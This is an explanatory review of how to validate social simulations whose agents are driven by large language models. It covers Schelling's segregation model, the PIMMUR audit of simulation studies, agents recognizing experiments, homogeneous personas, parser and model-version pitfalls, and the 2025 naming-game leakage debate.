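# Validating language-model social simulations with methods from agent-based modeling

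## What is a language-model social simulation, and what would make it valid?

A language-model social simulation is a computer simulation of several interacting agents whose decisions or messages come from a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It is a recent branch of agent-based modeling, in which many agents interact inside a program and the researcher looks for group patterns that nobody wrote into any single agent. Researchers have built agent-based models of traffic, epidemics, markets and flocking birds.

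Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, trace agent-based modeling in social science to the early 1970s. It spread in the 1990s as computing became cheaper, then stalled after 2010, when critics objected that modelers chose their agents' rules by intuition and seldom tested the results against data. Language models have since revived the method. They address another old complaint, that rule-following agents are too simple to resemble people, but they don't resolve the objection about testing.

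### Schelling's segregation model

The standard first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he asked how much separation between two groups individual choices alone could produce. He scattered 138 counters, a mix of stars and zeros, at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving about a third of the squares empty. A counter's neighbors were the occupants of the eight squares around it. If fewer than half of them were of its own kind, Schelling called the counter "discontent" and moved it to the nearest empty square where at least half would be. He repeated this until no counter was discontent.

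A star with five neighbors, two stars and three zeros, moves because its share of like neighbors is 2/5, below the threshold of 1/2. One of the stars it leaves behind had four neighbors, two of each kind, so its share was exactly 1/2 and it could stay. That star now has three neighbors, only one of them a star. Its share has dropped to 1/3, so it must move too, although neither its position nor its threshold has changed. In the first star's new neighborhood, its arrival may also push a nearby zero's share below 1/2.

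On Schelling's board, 43 counters began discontent. At the start, zeros had on average 53% like neighbors and stars 46%, about what chance would give. In one of the two final boards he printed from this start, the averages were five-sixths for zeros and four-fifths for stars, though the rule never required more than half. The share of counters with no unlike neighbors rose from about 10% to about 40%. The other board, which he reached by moving the counters in a different order, was even more segregated. Segregation rose more than proportionally with the threshold. Raising the required share of like neighbors from about a third to half raised the ratio of like to unlike neighbors from below 1.5 to above 4.

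### What changes when a language model replaces the rule

The decision rule takes a few lines of code. The program counts the neighbors of the agent's own type, divides by the total number of neighbors, and moves the agent if the result is below the threshold. This is a rule-based model. Anyone can read the rule, and a run (one execution from start to finish) repeats exactly if it starts from the same random seed.

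Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SocioVerse2*, a simulation platform, use a notation that shows which part of a simulation a language model replaces. Behavior is a function of a population and its environment, B = f(P, E), and behavior in turn updates the environment, E<sub>t+1</sub> = g(E<sub>t</sub>, B<sub>t</sub>). A rule-based model and a language-model simulation can share the population, the starting environment and the update function g, and differ only in f. Zhang and colleagues built each of ten classic models, including Schelling's, twice, once with the coded rule and once with a language model. Both versions receive the same observations and return the same kinds of action.

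With a language model, f is a procedure with several parts. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) sets out these parts to standardize how researchers describe them. Suppose a language model decides for one resident of Schelling's board. At each time step, the program first fetches the resident's persona, the description of the character that the agent is told to act as, such as a retired teacher who likes a quiet street. It then adds some memory of earlier steps, which might be a summary or a fixed number of recent rounds, such as the last five in one published simulation that Downes and colleagues rebuilt. Next, the program puts the state of the board into words ("you have five neighbors, and two belong to your group") and appends an instruction about the permitted answers. These pieces make up the prompt, the text that the model receives.

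The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the reply is a sample, the same prompt can produce "stay" once and "move" the next time. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Ordinary code called a parser then searches the reply for a permitted answer. If it finds none, the program may query the model again or use a default. The program then moves the resident on the board or leaves it in place. A move changes the surroundings of other residents. Finally, the program stores a record of the episode in memory for the next step.

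Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, made about the smallest possible change of this kind. In a Schelling model with roughly 320 agents, they used a language model only to decide which of one agent's neighbors were similar to it, and ordinary code did everything else. The prompt assigned the agent to a "Blue Team" or a "Red Team" and listed a message from each neighbor, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful". For each neighbor, the language model had to call one of two functions, adding one to the count of either similar or different neighbors.

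Even this task was too hard for the smaller models in preliminary checks. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, often picked the wrong function, and one with 2 billion stalled when it had three neighbors to classify. Models with 4 and 9 billion parameters passed. With the 4-billion model, the share of content agents rose from about 0.65 to nearly 1 within 60 steps, and statistical tests found no difference from the purely coded version. Twenty runs took 8,917 seconds, compared with 2 for the coded version. The agreement is weak evidence about a city where every resident is a language model, because a single agent's contentment shifts the share by only about 0.3 percentage points and the study required only that confidence intervals be no wider than 10 points.

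In a full language-model simulation, choosing the model in effect means choosing the agents' behavioral rule. Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026), in *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, ran 595 simulations of a social network while varying seven design choices, including the number of agents and the shape of the network. The language model mattered most, accounting for about 9% of the variance in how far the agents' opinions converged or diverged and about 27% of the variance in how easily a classifier could tell their conversations from human ones.

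### Two kinds of target system

A simulation's target system is the real system it is meant to help us understand. For most language-model simulations, this is a human population. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues call such a simulation a "silicon society". *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) presents simulated human subjects as an accessible source of data on human behavior.

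Other work studies the language models themselves. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) places language-model residents in a city based on Schelling's model. At each step a resident stays or moves to another block, and it may also post on a public message board or "like" a message there. The less popular half of the messages then disappears. The setup is close to Schelling's, but the paper uses it to study how language models treat one another. Researchers who want to know how a group of deployed AI agents will behave are also studying the models themselves.

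What counts as an error depends on whether the simulation is meant to represent people or AI agents. Larooij and Törnberg note that language models tend to write with exaggerated politeness. This distorts a simulation of a human neighborhood dispute, but it may be the finding in a study of how AI agents negotiate with each other, provided that the deployed agents write the same way.

### Verification, validation and calibration

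The vocabulary for judging simulations comes from engineering and operations research, where *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) gives the usual definitions. Verification is checking that the program does what its designer intended. For Schelling's model, this includes checking that a counter on the edge of the board has five adjacent squares, not eight. For a language-model version, it also includes checking that the prompt lists the right neighbors and that the parser does not read "I would rather not move" as a decision to move.

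Validation is checking that the model represents its target system well enough for its purpose. A program can pass every verification test and still not resemble any real city. Sargent distinguishes conceptual validation, which concerns the theories and assumptions behind the model, from operational validity, which concerns whether its output is accurate enough for the intended purpose within the domain where the model is meant to apply. Modelers should set the required accuracy before they start building, or soon after, since otherwise they can easily decide that whatever accuracy the model achieved was enough.

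Calibration means adjusting a model's free settings until its output fits known data. A modeler might tune Schelling's threshold until the board is as segregated as a particular city in the census. The fit shows that some threshold can reproduce that level of segregation, but not that the model is right, because the modeler chose the threshold to get that result. Modelers usually address this by building the model on one part of the data and testing it on the rest. In a language-model simulation, the wording of a persona and the choice of model can also act as free settings. An author who rewrites prompts until the agents "behave sensibly" is calibrating, even if the paper doesn't call it that.

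Sargent also distinguishes between the risk of rejecting a valid model (the builder's risk) and the risk of accepting an invalid one (the user's risk). He thinks modelers must keep the user's risk small. A model that is too inaccurate under one set of conditions in its intended domain is invalid, but success under many sets does not guarantee success under the next.

None of this makes a simulation valid in general. Schelling's model answers very well whether mild preferences can produce strong separation, because a single run in which they do is enough to show that they can. It is a poor account of segregation in American cities. The notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation actually arose in the United States. Schelling deliberately left out organized discrimination and sorting by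 income, and he acknowledged that the process he was modeling might rank only third behind them.

The same holds for language-model agents. In *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025) see practical value in using them for interactive simulations and serious games, but have much stronger doubts about using them to explain or predict. A training exercise for city planners needs simulated residents who respond plausibly, while a forecast of a housing subsidy's effects has to get the number of residents who move right. When nobody can observe the target, as with a policy that no government has tried, Sargent thinks researchers usually can't reach very high confidence in a model. They can then only explore the model's behavior thoroughly and compare it with other models.

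### Why one match proves little

Schelling's paper gives a good reason for caution when a simulation reproduces an observed pattern, because two different rules in it produced almost the same map. The earlier rule required that a counter not be outnumbered by neighbors of the other kind. In one variant, Schelling dropped this ratio and instead required each counter to have three neighbors of its own kind among the eight surrounding squares, so that an unlike neighbor counted the same as an empty square. On the resulting board, just over 75% of neighbors were alike, and 38% of counters had no neighbor of the other kind, against about 40% before.

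An observer with only the map cannot tell which rule produced it. The strength of evidence for one mechanism over another depends on the ratio of the probabilities that each assigns to that evidence, and here the ratio is close to one. Schelling himself concluded that observers usually cannot infer individual motives from aggregate patterns. Larooij and Törnberg make the more general point that an agent-based model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to explain a pattern, but not that it is necessary.

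The two rules differ in which individual counters move. A counter with three like and five unlike neighbors moves under the first rule, because 3/8 is less than half, but stays under the second. A counter with only two neighbors, both alike, stays under the first rule and moves under the second. Data on who moves, and from where, could therefore distinguish between the two explanations even though the overall level of segregation cannot. With language-model agents, researchers also have to rule out another explanation, which is that the model may be reproducing the results of segregation studies described in its training data.

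Agent-based modelers have several ways to test a simulation that are more demanding than checking for a single match. A simulation has face validity if knowledgeable people, or a model standing in for them, judge that it looks right. Docking aligns two independently built models to test whether they produce equivalent results. In replication, a researcher rebuilds a published simulation from its description to check whether it reproduces the reported result. Sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs and assumptions to find which ones change the output. Pattern-oriented validation accepts a model only if it reproduces several observed patterns at once, at more than one level, such as the overall degree of segregation and the record of individual moves.

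### The field in 2026

Language-model simulations have grown quickly in size and number. *Generative Agents* (2023), which started the current wave, had 25 characters in a hand-built village. Zhang and colleagues report that later platforms reached 10,000 agents in a simulated city and one million on a simulated social network. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "LLM social simulation" on March 31, 2026, and got 4,200 results for that year alone. That count includes many papers that only mention the subject, but it gives an idea of the pace.

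Many language-model social simulations have not been tested thoroughly. According to *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026), much of the literature offers a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism, gives little information on how much results vary between runs, and makes few comparisons with a simpler baseline. Larooij and Törnberg's review of the field reached a similar conclusion.

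*Position: Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), calls on researchers to shift from expanding the field to consolidating it. It describes evaluation methods as sparse, inconsistent and rarely shared between disciplines, and warns that unvalidated simulators may be used in high-stakes settings. It proposes shared benchmarks, open data and repeatable evaluation protocols. Common benchmarks would make simulations easier to compare, but a good score on one would support using a simulation for the purpose that benchmark represents, not automatically for other purposes.

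A second ICML 2026 paper, *Position: LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, argues that how much testing a simulation needs depends on its research question. It focuses on the risk that language-model agents all tend to behave like the same average person. Most of the studies it reviewed compared their output with real data, but fewer than half examined how much behavior varied between agents, and most of those found less variety than in human populations. Some questions can be studied without this variety. Schelling, for example, gave all counters of the same type the same threshold and still got his result. But a lack of variety would undermine a simulation of how a dissenting minority wins over a town, because the process depends on differences between agents.

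## What can go wrong that could not go wrong with coded rules?

Language-model agents can fail in ways that the counters in Schelling's segregation model, which followed a fixed rule, could not. An agent may recognize the experiment from its prompt, or the prompt may tell it to produce the result that the researcher hopes to see. Agents that share one model may behave too much alike, and training may have made them all unusually polite or agreeable. Readers never see how the surrounding software handles some cases, such as an answer that it cannot parse. The provider may also change or withdraw the model between runs. Several of these failures have milder forms in rule-based models, where a reader of the code can usually find them.

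### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports an audit of 576 simulation studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR is an acronym for six principles, which the researchers drew from a pilot review of 39 papers. The researchers registered their plan in advance, searched four databases, and used language models to screen 2,575 records and extract the details of each study. They then applied a fixed rule for each principle.

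| Principle | What it requires | When the audit counted it as met | Studies meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, thinking style or values | Agents had at least one of six kinds of description, such as demographic traits or a role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | One agent's output could affect another agent | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from round to round | The study had several rounds and agents kept some record of them | 83.5% |
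| Minimal-Control | Prompts do not push agents toward the expected result | Fewer than three of six language models found steering | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents do not know the hypothesis or design | Fewer than three of six language models identified the experiment | 37.7% |
| Realism | Claims about people rest on data about people | The study compared its output with human data | 36.1% |

By these rules, 91.1% of the studies broke at least one principle and only 14 satisfied all six. The percentages in the table leave out studies with missing information, such as unpublished prompts. The team suspects that these studies more often violated the principle in question than satisfied it, so it treats the percentages as upper bounds.

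Some of the rules for judging studies are also cruder than the principles. A study with a single round automatically fails Memory, even if its question concerns a one-time decision. A study passes Profile if it gives agents different descriptions, whether or not they then behave differently. Critics also complained about a lack of realism in rule-based models, so a low score on Realism is not a new problem. Minimal-Control and Unawareness bear most directly on language models, and fewer than half of the studies met either one.

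### Agents that recognize the experiment

Language models are trained on text that includes textbooks and papers on famous social experiments. When a prompt describes two players and a table of payoffs, the model may associate it with that material. It can then give the answer that theory predicts, or the one that seems most admirable, instead of the one the simulated person would give. This can happen even without leakage, that is, when the particular finding is not in the training data.

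To measure how often models recognize an experiment, the PIMMUR team gave a model the instructions from each study and then told it to forget them. The model had to infer what the user intended, say whether the instructions replicated a social experiment, and name the phenomenon under study. Three language models judged the answers, which counted only if they correctly named the phenomenon and described its mechanism. The six models tested were GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3. Overall, they identified the experiment in 65.2% of cases, with individual models ranging from about 60% to 72%.

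The rate depended heavily on the subject. The models identified 95% of bargaining games and 91% of public-goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. They identified only 8% of simulations of crowds and movement, though the audit included just ten of those.

In the pilot review, older models such as GPT-4o identified the experiment in 50.8% of cases. *The PIMMUR Principles* interprets the later increase as a sign that more capable models make less suitable subjects. That is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the difference may come from the prompts.

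The test question is leading because it indicates that there is an intention to uncover and suggests that it may be a social experiment. An agent in a running simulation doesn't get that hint. Many of the audited studies also used older models than the six in the test. The 65.2% figure therefore measures how recognizable published prompts are to current models, but not how often the original agents recognized their experiments or whether they acted on it.

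Recognizing the theory being tested can change how a model's agents behave, though it does not always do so. The best evidence that it can comes from a simulation of social balance, the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that people prefer consistent relationships, for instance by siding with a friend against the friend's enemy. The original prompt told each agent who liked whom and asked whether its new opinion of another agent would be negative or positive. About 61% of the groups ended up balanced, and agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. The PIMMUR team then revised the simulation in steps. Changing how agents interacted made almost no difference. Varying the agents' profiles lowered the balanced share by 14 percentage points, and the changes meant to hide the theory lowered it by 26 points.

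The effect of recognition itself is probably smaller than 26 points. That figure is the whole gap between the original and the fully revised simulation, and the last step may account for only about 12 points of it. Hiding the theory also hid facts from the agents, who now had to work out from conversation who liked whom. An agent that doesn't know two of its friends are enemies has no reason to choose between them. In a different simulation, of a growing friendship network, the team stopped showing agents how many friends everyone had, and the characteristic pattern of a few very popular members still appeared.

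Experiments on people have a similar problem. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that let participants guess what an experimenter expects. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1959 study by Martin Orne in which the effect under study appeared only among subjects who could state the hypothesis. It also cites a 1991 finding that economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that economic theory predicts. The second case is less clear, because people who choose to study economics may already differ from other students.

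A language-model agent may recognize the experiment it is in, which a coded rule cannot do because it responds only to the variables the modeler gives it. Asking a human subject to guess the hypothesis can spoil the rest of the session, but a researcher can ask a copy of the agent and then discard the copy. If the copy recognizes the experiment, the researcher can disguise the setting, keep the information the same, and see whether the result changes.

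### Prompts that dictate the outcome

Agents in a fake news simulation published in 2024 were told that humans often exhibit confirmation bias, the habit of favoring information that fits what one already believes, and that the agents should "demonstrate a similar tendency". The study then reported that beliefs in the simulated population converged in a human-like way. When the PIMMUR team removed the instruction, the average share of agents who ended up believing the news fell from 56% to 33%, which means that much of the original result came from the agents following the instruction.

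To estimate how common such prompts are, the team showed six language models each study's prompt and goal, and asked whether the wording steered agents toward that goal. The models flagged 50.6% of the prompts on average, but Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 27% and GPT-5.6 Terra 72%. The team compared these answers with human judgments of 33 simulations using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The average kappa was 0.49, and Gemini's was 0.24. The models tended to flag personality traits that the human judges considered a legitimate part of a persona. The 50.6% figure is therefore a rough estimate, and a single model's judgment of a single prompt is unreliable.

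Whether an instruction is a fault depends on the research question. A researcher can tell agents to be selfish in order to learn how selfish people behave in a public-goods game, but the same instruction would ruin a study of whether people in general contribute. Under the audit's criterion, an instruction was a fault if the simulation could still run without it and the reported phenomenon would then probably disappear. Telling agents to talk to their neighbors is therefore acceptable in a study of rumors, which can't run without that instruction, but telling them to be skeptical of what their neighbors say is a fault.

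Rule-based modelers can also build in their conclusions. If every agent copies the opinion of a random neighbor, the population will end up agreeing, and mathematicians can calculate how quickly. But a reader can see the copying rule and how strong it is. The instruction "Demonstrate a similar tendency" doesn't specify a strength, and the only way to find out how much it affects the result is to delete it and run the simulation again.

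### The average persona

A simulated population can resemble a human one on average while its members are far too similar to each other. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the second ICML paper described above, uses the mean to analyze whether typical behavior matches that of people, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) to analyze whether individuals differ as much as people do.

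The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model of riots shows how much the variance can matter. Suppose 100 people are in a square and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, the next has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts rioting, then the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. The mean threshold is 49.5, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 29.

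If we replace the crowd with 100 language-model agents, half with a threshold of 49 and half with a threshold of 50, the mean is still 49.5, but the standard deviation is only 0.5. No agent is willing to start, so nobody riots. A researcher who checked only the mean would find a perfect match with the original crowd, in which everyone riots. Even if every threshold in the original crowd moved only a tenth of the way toward the mean, the lowest would be about 5, and there would still be no riot.

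For other questions, the mean is enough. A charity receives $1,000 whether 100 residents give $10 each or half of them give $20 and the rest give nothing. Variety matters when the outcome depends on unusual individuals, such as the first rioter, or on chains of reactions between people who differ.

In most measurements, the models' responses vary too little. Wu and colleagues give the example of a game won by the player whose guess is closest to two-thirds of the average. GPT-4's most common guesses (33, 50 and 66) matched people's, but it chose other numbers much less often than they did. In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), the agents' overall conclusions pointed in the same direction as survey data, but their responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's.

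Making personas more detailed may not restore the missing variety. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that adding attributes to personas brought them closer together in a model's internal representation of text, and that prompt length did not explain the effect. Where human subgroups disagreed more about politics, morality or the appeal of websites, the corresponding agents did not reliably disagree more. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found that extra training aimed specifically at playing personas did not restore the variety either. The 85.4% of audited studies that met the Profile principle gave their agents different descriptions, but this does not show that the agents acted differently.

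Language-model agents can vary erratically from one reply to the next and still be near-copies of one another, because random sampling does not give them lasting individual differences. Suppose half of a town's residents always vote yes and half always vote no, while every agent in a simulation of the town votes at random with equal probability. A single vote would look much the same in both. Over ten votes, though, half of the residents would vote no every time, while each agent would have about a one in a thousand chance of doing so.

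The cause is uncertain. Wu and colleagues blame training models to predict text, which they think rewards common expressions and suppresses rare ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that predicted text perfectly would produce rare views as often as people express them. Later training, which makes models more helpful and harmless, may also narrow their behavior. *The Chameleon's Limit* considers this plausible but unproven.

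Of the 21 papers that Wu and colleagues reviewed, 14 checked the mean against a human benchmark and nine checked the variance. Nine of the 21 studied questions that depend heavily on differences between agents, such as how opinions polarize, but only four of those checked both the mean and the variance.

Many rule-based models also have identical agents, but the modeler chooses that and can easily change it, for example by drawing each agent's threshold from a survey and running the program again. *Too Human to Model* (2025) compares rule-based and language-model versions of a model of how an innovation spreads, and points out that the language-model version has no such clear controls. If the adoption curve is wrong, the modeler may have to rewrite prompts, personas or the memory system without knowing in advance what each change will do.

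### Dispositions left by training

Training can also move a model's average behavior away from that of humans. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually refine it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare its replies, and further training makes the kind of reply they prefer more likely. This produces a pleasant assistant, but a simulated town meeting may need residents who are stubborn, spiteful or rude. If an agent gives way in an argument because its training favors agreement, a researcher may mistake this for social influence.

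Taillandier and colleagues identify two such habits. One is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is speaking. The other is a tendency to avoid portraying aggression and conflict, which could lead a simulation of radicalization to miss its worst plausible outcomes. They distinguish these from biases that simulated people should have, such as loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Removing every bias would therefore make the agents less realistic.

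Experiments with the prisoner's dilemma have measured how readily language models cooperate. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. One study discussed by Wu and colleagues found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave opponents who betrayed them up to 30% of the time, and went on cooperating far more than people do. A simulation of trust built on these models could greatly overstate how well cooperation among people survives betrayal.

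Agreeableness varies between studies, however, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. Another study found that some models never cooperated again after a betrayal, and a third found that most models used up a shared resource they should have preserved. Llama 3 behaved more exploitatively than Llama 2. Because the games and prompts differed as well as the models, these studies don't establish a fixed disposition for any model, but they do show that researchers have to measure a model's agreeableness in the setting they are simulating.

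One way to trace where a disposition comes from is to run the same scenario on a base model, which has not had the later training. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a guide to methods, recommends this comparison along with tests on several model families and versions. Rule-based models also have built-in dispositions, such as the perfect rationality of consumers in many economic models, but the modeler chose them and normally states them as assumptions.

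### Hidden software choices

Small decisions in the code that turns a model's replies into actions can change the data. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, ran an experiment in two independently written programs. In each run, two of four agents each held a different half of an arithmetic problem. They could solve it only by finding each other's half in a data store, and nobody told them the store was shared. The researchers counted how often any agent read an entry that another had written.

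The second program accepted a reply only if it was a single object in JSON, a standard format for structured data, but Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote prose before the object. Two invalid replies in a row eliminated an agent, so the researchers had to exclude all 50 of that model's runs. The first program's parser, which ignored anything before the first brace or after the last, would have accepted 308 of the 309 rejected replies. When the second researcher switched to this kind of parser and to the original prompts, the model completed all 50 runs, and its agents read one another's entries in every run.

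The route a request takes to a model can affect the reply. Abrahamsson and colleagues sent the same 50 requests to GPT-5.4 mini directly through OpenAI and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers. None of the direct replies contained several JSON objects, but seven of the OpenRouter replies did in one test and eight in another. In the rebuilt experiment, 49 of the 50 runs with a related model, GPT-5.4, failed because the parser rejected replies of this kind.

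Other programs keep unreadable answers and assign them a meaning. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), agents choose between actions A and B. If a reply contains more than the letter, the program takes the first A or B that stands alone as a word, so it would read "A safer choice is B" as A. If it finds neither letter, it records an error and counts the answer as B. If 40 of 100 replies chose B and another 5 were unreadable, the program would report 45 choices of B.

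The way a simulation handles unreadable replies matters more when parsing fails often. When Downes and colleagues changed how their rebuilt simulation handled them, the share of runs settling on each convention stayed exactly the same, because fewer than 1% of replies were affected. Readers could judge the risk from a published failure rate, but few papers give one.

Errors can also enter when a program counts behavior. In one condition of the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, GPT-5 nano agents appeared to use each other's entries in 17 of 50 runs. Most of these cases were accidents in which agents saved notes under the same generic name, such as "calc", overwrote each other's work, and then read back the wrong value. A stricter count, which ignored any entry name that the agent reading the entry had used before, left only two runs.

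Rule-based models also have hidden choices. Schelling got different final boards by moving the same counters in a different order. Language-model simulations have the same scheduling problem and add other choices, including how much of an agent's memory to cut when the prompt gets too long. According to *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, such details can dominate the results without anyone noticing. A parser may also have to interpret the agents' decisions, which in a rule-based model are already numbers or categories.

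### Models that change or disappear

Most researchers do not control the model that serves as their agents' behavioral rule. A provider can update a hosted model without changing its name, so identical code may give different results a few months later. Wu and colleagues describe a study of simulated survey respondents in which answers generated in April 2023 differed from those generated in July. The risk may be greater in a social simulation, because agents read each other's replies and a small shift can build up over many rounds.

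Published records rarely contain enough detail to detect such a change. Some providers send each reply with a system fingerprint, a code identifying the configuration that produced the reply. Downes and colleagues found no fingerprint in the 28 papers they reviewed. They recommend reporting it with the exact model version, the provider and the date of access. These details can show that two runs used different systems, but they can't restore access to the earlier system.

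It is worse when a provider retires a model, because outsiders can no longer run the original simulation. They have to substitute another model, which may recognize more experiments or tend to behave differently. If they don't get the same result, they can't easily tell whether the original finding was wrong or the new agents are different. Researchers can avoid this by using a model whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) they can download and archive.

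Nobody can reconstruct a withdrawn language model from its name and a list of prompts. Rule-based models also become hard to run as programming languages and operating systems change, but the agents' behavior is written in the code, which a later researcher can translate into a new programming language.

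## Are the agents producing the result or recalling it?

A simulation can end in a well-known pattern because its agents' interactions produced it, or because the language model was trained on descriptions of the pattern and generated replies to match. When the finding is in the training data, which is called leakage, the second explanation is easy to suspect but hard to prove. Researchers ran into this difficulty in 2025 when they argued over a simulation in which agents had to agree on a name.

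### The naming game

The naming game models how a group comes to share a convention, such as a word for a new object, when nobody is in charge. In each interaction, the program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ, and they remember what happened in later interactions.

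No name is better than any other, so an agent has to guess what its next partner will choose. If the partner picks a given name with probability p, choosing that name earns 100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50 points on average. With ten equally popular names, p is 1/10 and the average is a loss of 35 points. The average becomes positive once more than a third of potential partners use the name. Agents therefore tend to score better by choosing names they have met often, which makes those names even more common.

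In the classic version, each coded agent keeps a list of names and, after a match, deletes every name except the one that matched. Populations of these agents settle on a single name. Groups of people did the same in a laboratory experiment that Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli published in 2015.

### The 2025 experiment

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, replaced the coded agents with language models. Their standard population had 24 agents, which chose from ten names (single letters of the alphabet) and each remembered their last five interactions. The prompt described a game between two players and instructed the agent to maximize its own points, without mentioning a population. The program reshuffled the list of letters for every agent at every turn, so that no letter had a consistent advantage from its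 position. The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three generations of Llama, and each population consisted of copies of one model.

All four models reached a shared convention. Three did so by population round 15 (a measure of time that scales with group size), and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also converged, as did groups choosing from 26 names.

The groups favored some letters over others even when individual agents had no preference, an effect Ashery and colleagues call collective bias. In a version with only two names, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents without any memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By an agent's third interaction, the figure had risen to 56.3%, because agents responded differently to histories that were identical except for swapped letters. An agent that had played M against Q and then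 Q against M chose M 84.8% of the time, but an agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45.1% of the time. As a result, agents met M more often in successful interactions, which strengthened their preference for it.

The team also tested how easily a minority could overturn a convention. They started populations in full agreement on one name, then added committed agents that always played the other. In a well-known experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough. In the simulations, the share needed depended on the model and the starting name, ranging from 2% with Llama 3 (about one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations that started on the less favored name abandoned it without any committed agents.

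### Barrie and Törnberg's critique

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. One was that the simulation's code contained the classic rule of deleting every name except the matched one. Because this rule makes later matches on that name more likely, they considered it trivial that the language model went on to pick it.

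Their main objection was that the models may have been recalling the result from their training data, which probably includes the literature on coordination games. Agents that work out a convention through interaction would produce the same record of choices as agents that copy the behavior described in that literature.

Barrie and Törnberg showed the original game description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any existing model or theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. GPT-4.1 classified the answers, and the researchers checked its classifications by hand. Most models identified the setup as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best move. Fewer, though still many, predicted the global outcome. GPT-4.1's own answer linked the setup to the formation of social conventions and predicted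 rapid convergence on one repeated action, but did not mention the naming game.

Barrie and Törnberg doubted that disguising the names would help, because the structure of the game would still be visible. They suggested inventing a new game, but concluded that leakage may be intractable unless researchers strictly control the training data.

### The reply

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the original team defended the deletion rule as a standard part of the game. The rule also treats all names alike, so it cannot by itself explain why groups favored M over Q or how a minority overturned a convention.

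On leakage, they argued that the models had misunderstood the game they were in. GPT-4.1 had described two players searching for a common choice and then sticking to it. The team also asked several models, five times each, whether the opponent was a single player or a whole population, and every answer was a single player. An agent acting on that belief would keep using the first name that matched. In a population, this would prevent consensus, since different pairs match first on different names.

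In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues also pointed to the experiments with committed minorities. Once everyone agrees on a name, the textbook advice is to keep using it, yet the agents abandoned it when enough others used a different one. Llama 3.1 populations even switched names without that pressure. The researchers added that a model may recognize a game and still respond only to the prompt, but acknowledged that this is hard to test conclusively.

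### Knowing a result and using it

Barrie and Törnberg showed that many models could roughly predict how such a game ends. Convergence is therefore weak evidence for anything beyond recall, since it would be expected whether the agents produced the result or recalled it. But their test, like the PIMMUR team's recognition test, doesn't show whether agents use that knowledge during a run.

The reply is right that the advice the models gave cannot produce a consensus. A slightly more flexible strategy also fails. Suppose agents repeat a name after a match and switch to their partner's name after a mismatch, as the Llama 3.1 agents almost always did after their first interaction. When an agent using Q meets an agent using M, they swap names, so a group with 12 of each will always have 12 of each. Consensus must therefore depend on how agents respond to longer, mixed histories.

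However, a model could have learned how to respond to mixed histories from its training data. An agent that picks whichever name has been most common lately can help a group reach consensus, and it will also adopt a committed minority's name once that minority's choices fill its memory. The minority experiments thus rule out agents that stick to a predetermined outcome, but not agents that follow a strategy learned from game theory.

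*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) helps narrow the disagreement. It replaces each live model with a fixed table that gives the probability of choosing each of two names for every possible state of an agent's memory. The tables are based on the behavior of four language models, and populations that use them closely reproduce the dynamics of populations of live models. Looking up a probability in a table involves no planning for a global outcome, so the convergence comes from many local choices. It remains unclear where the probabilities come from, and training on the literature may have shaped them.

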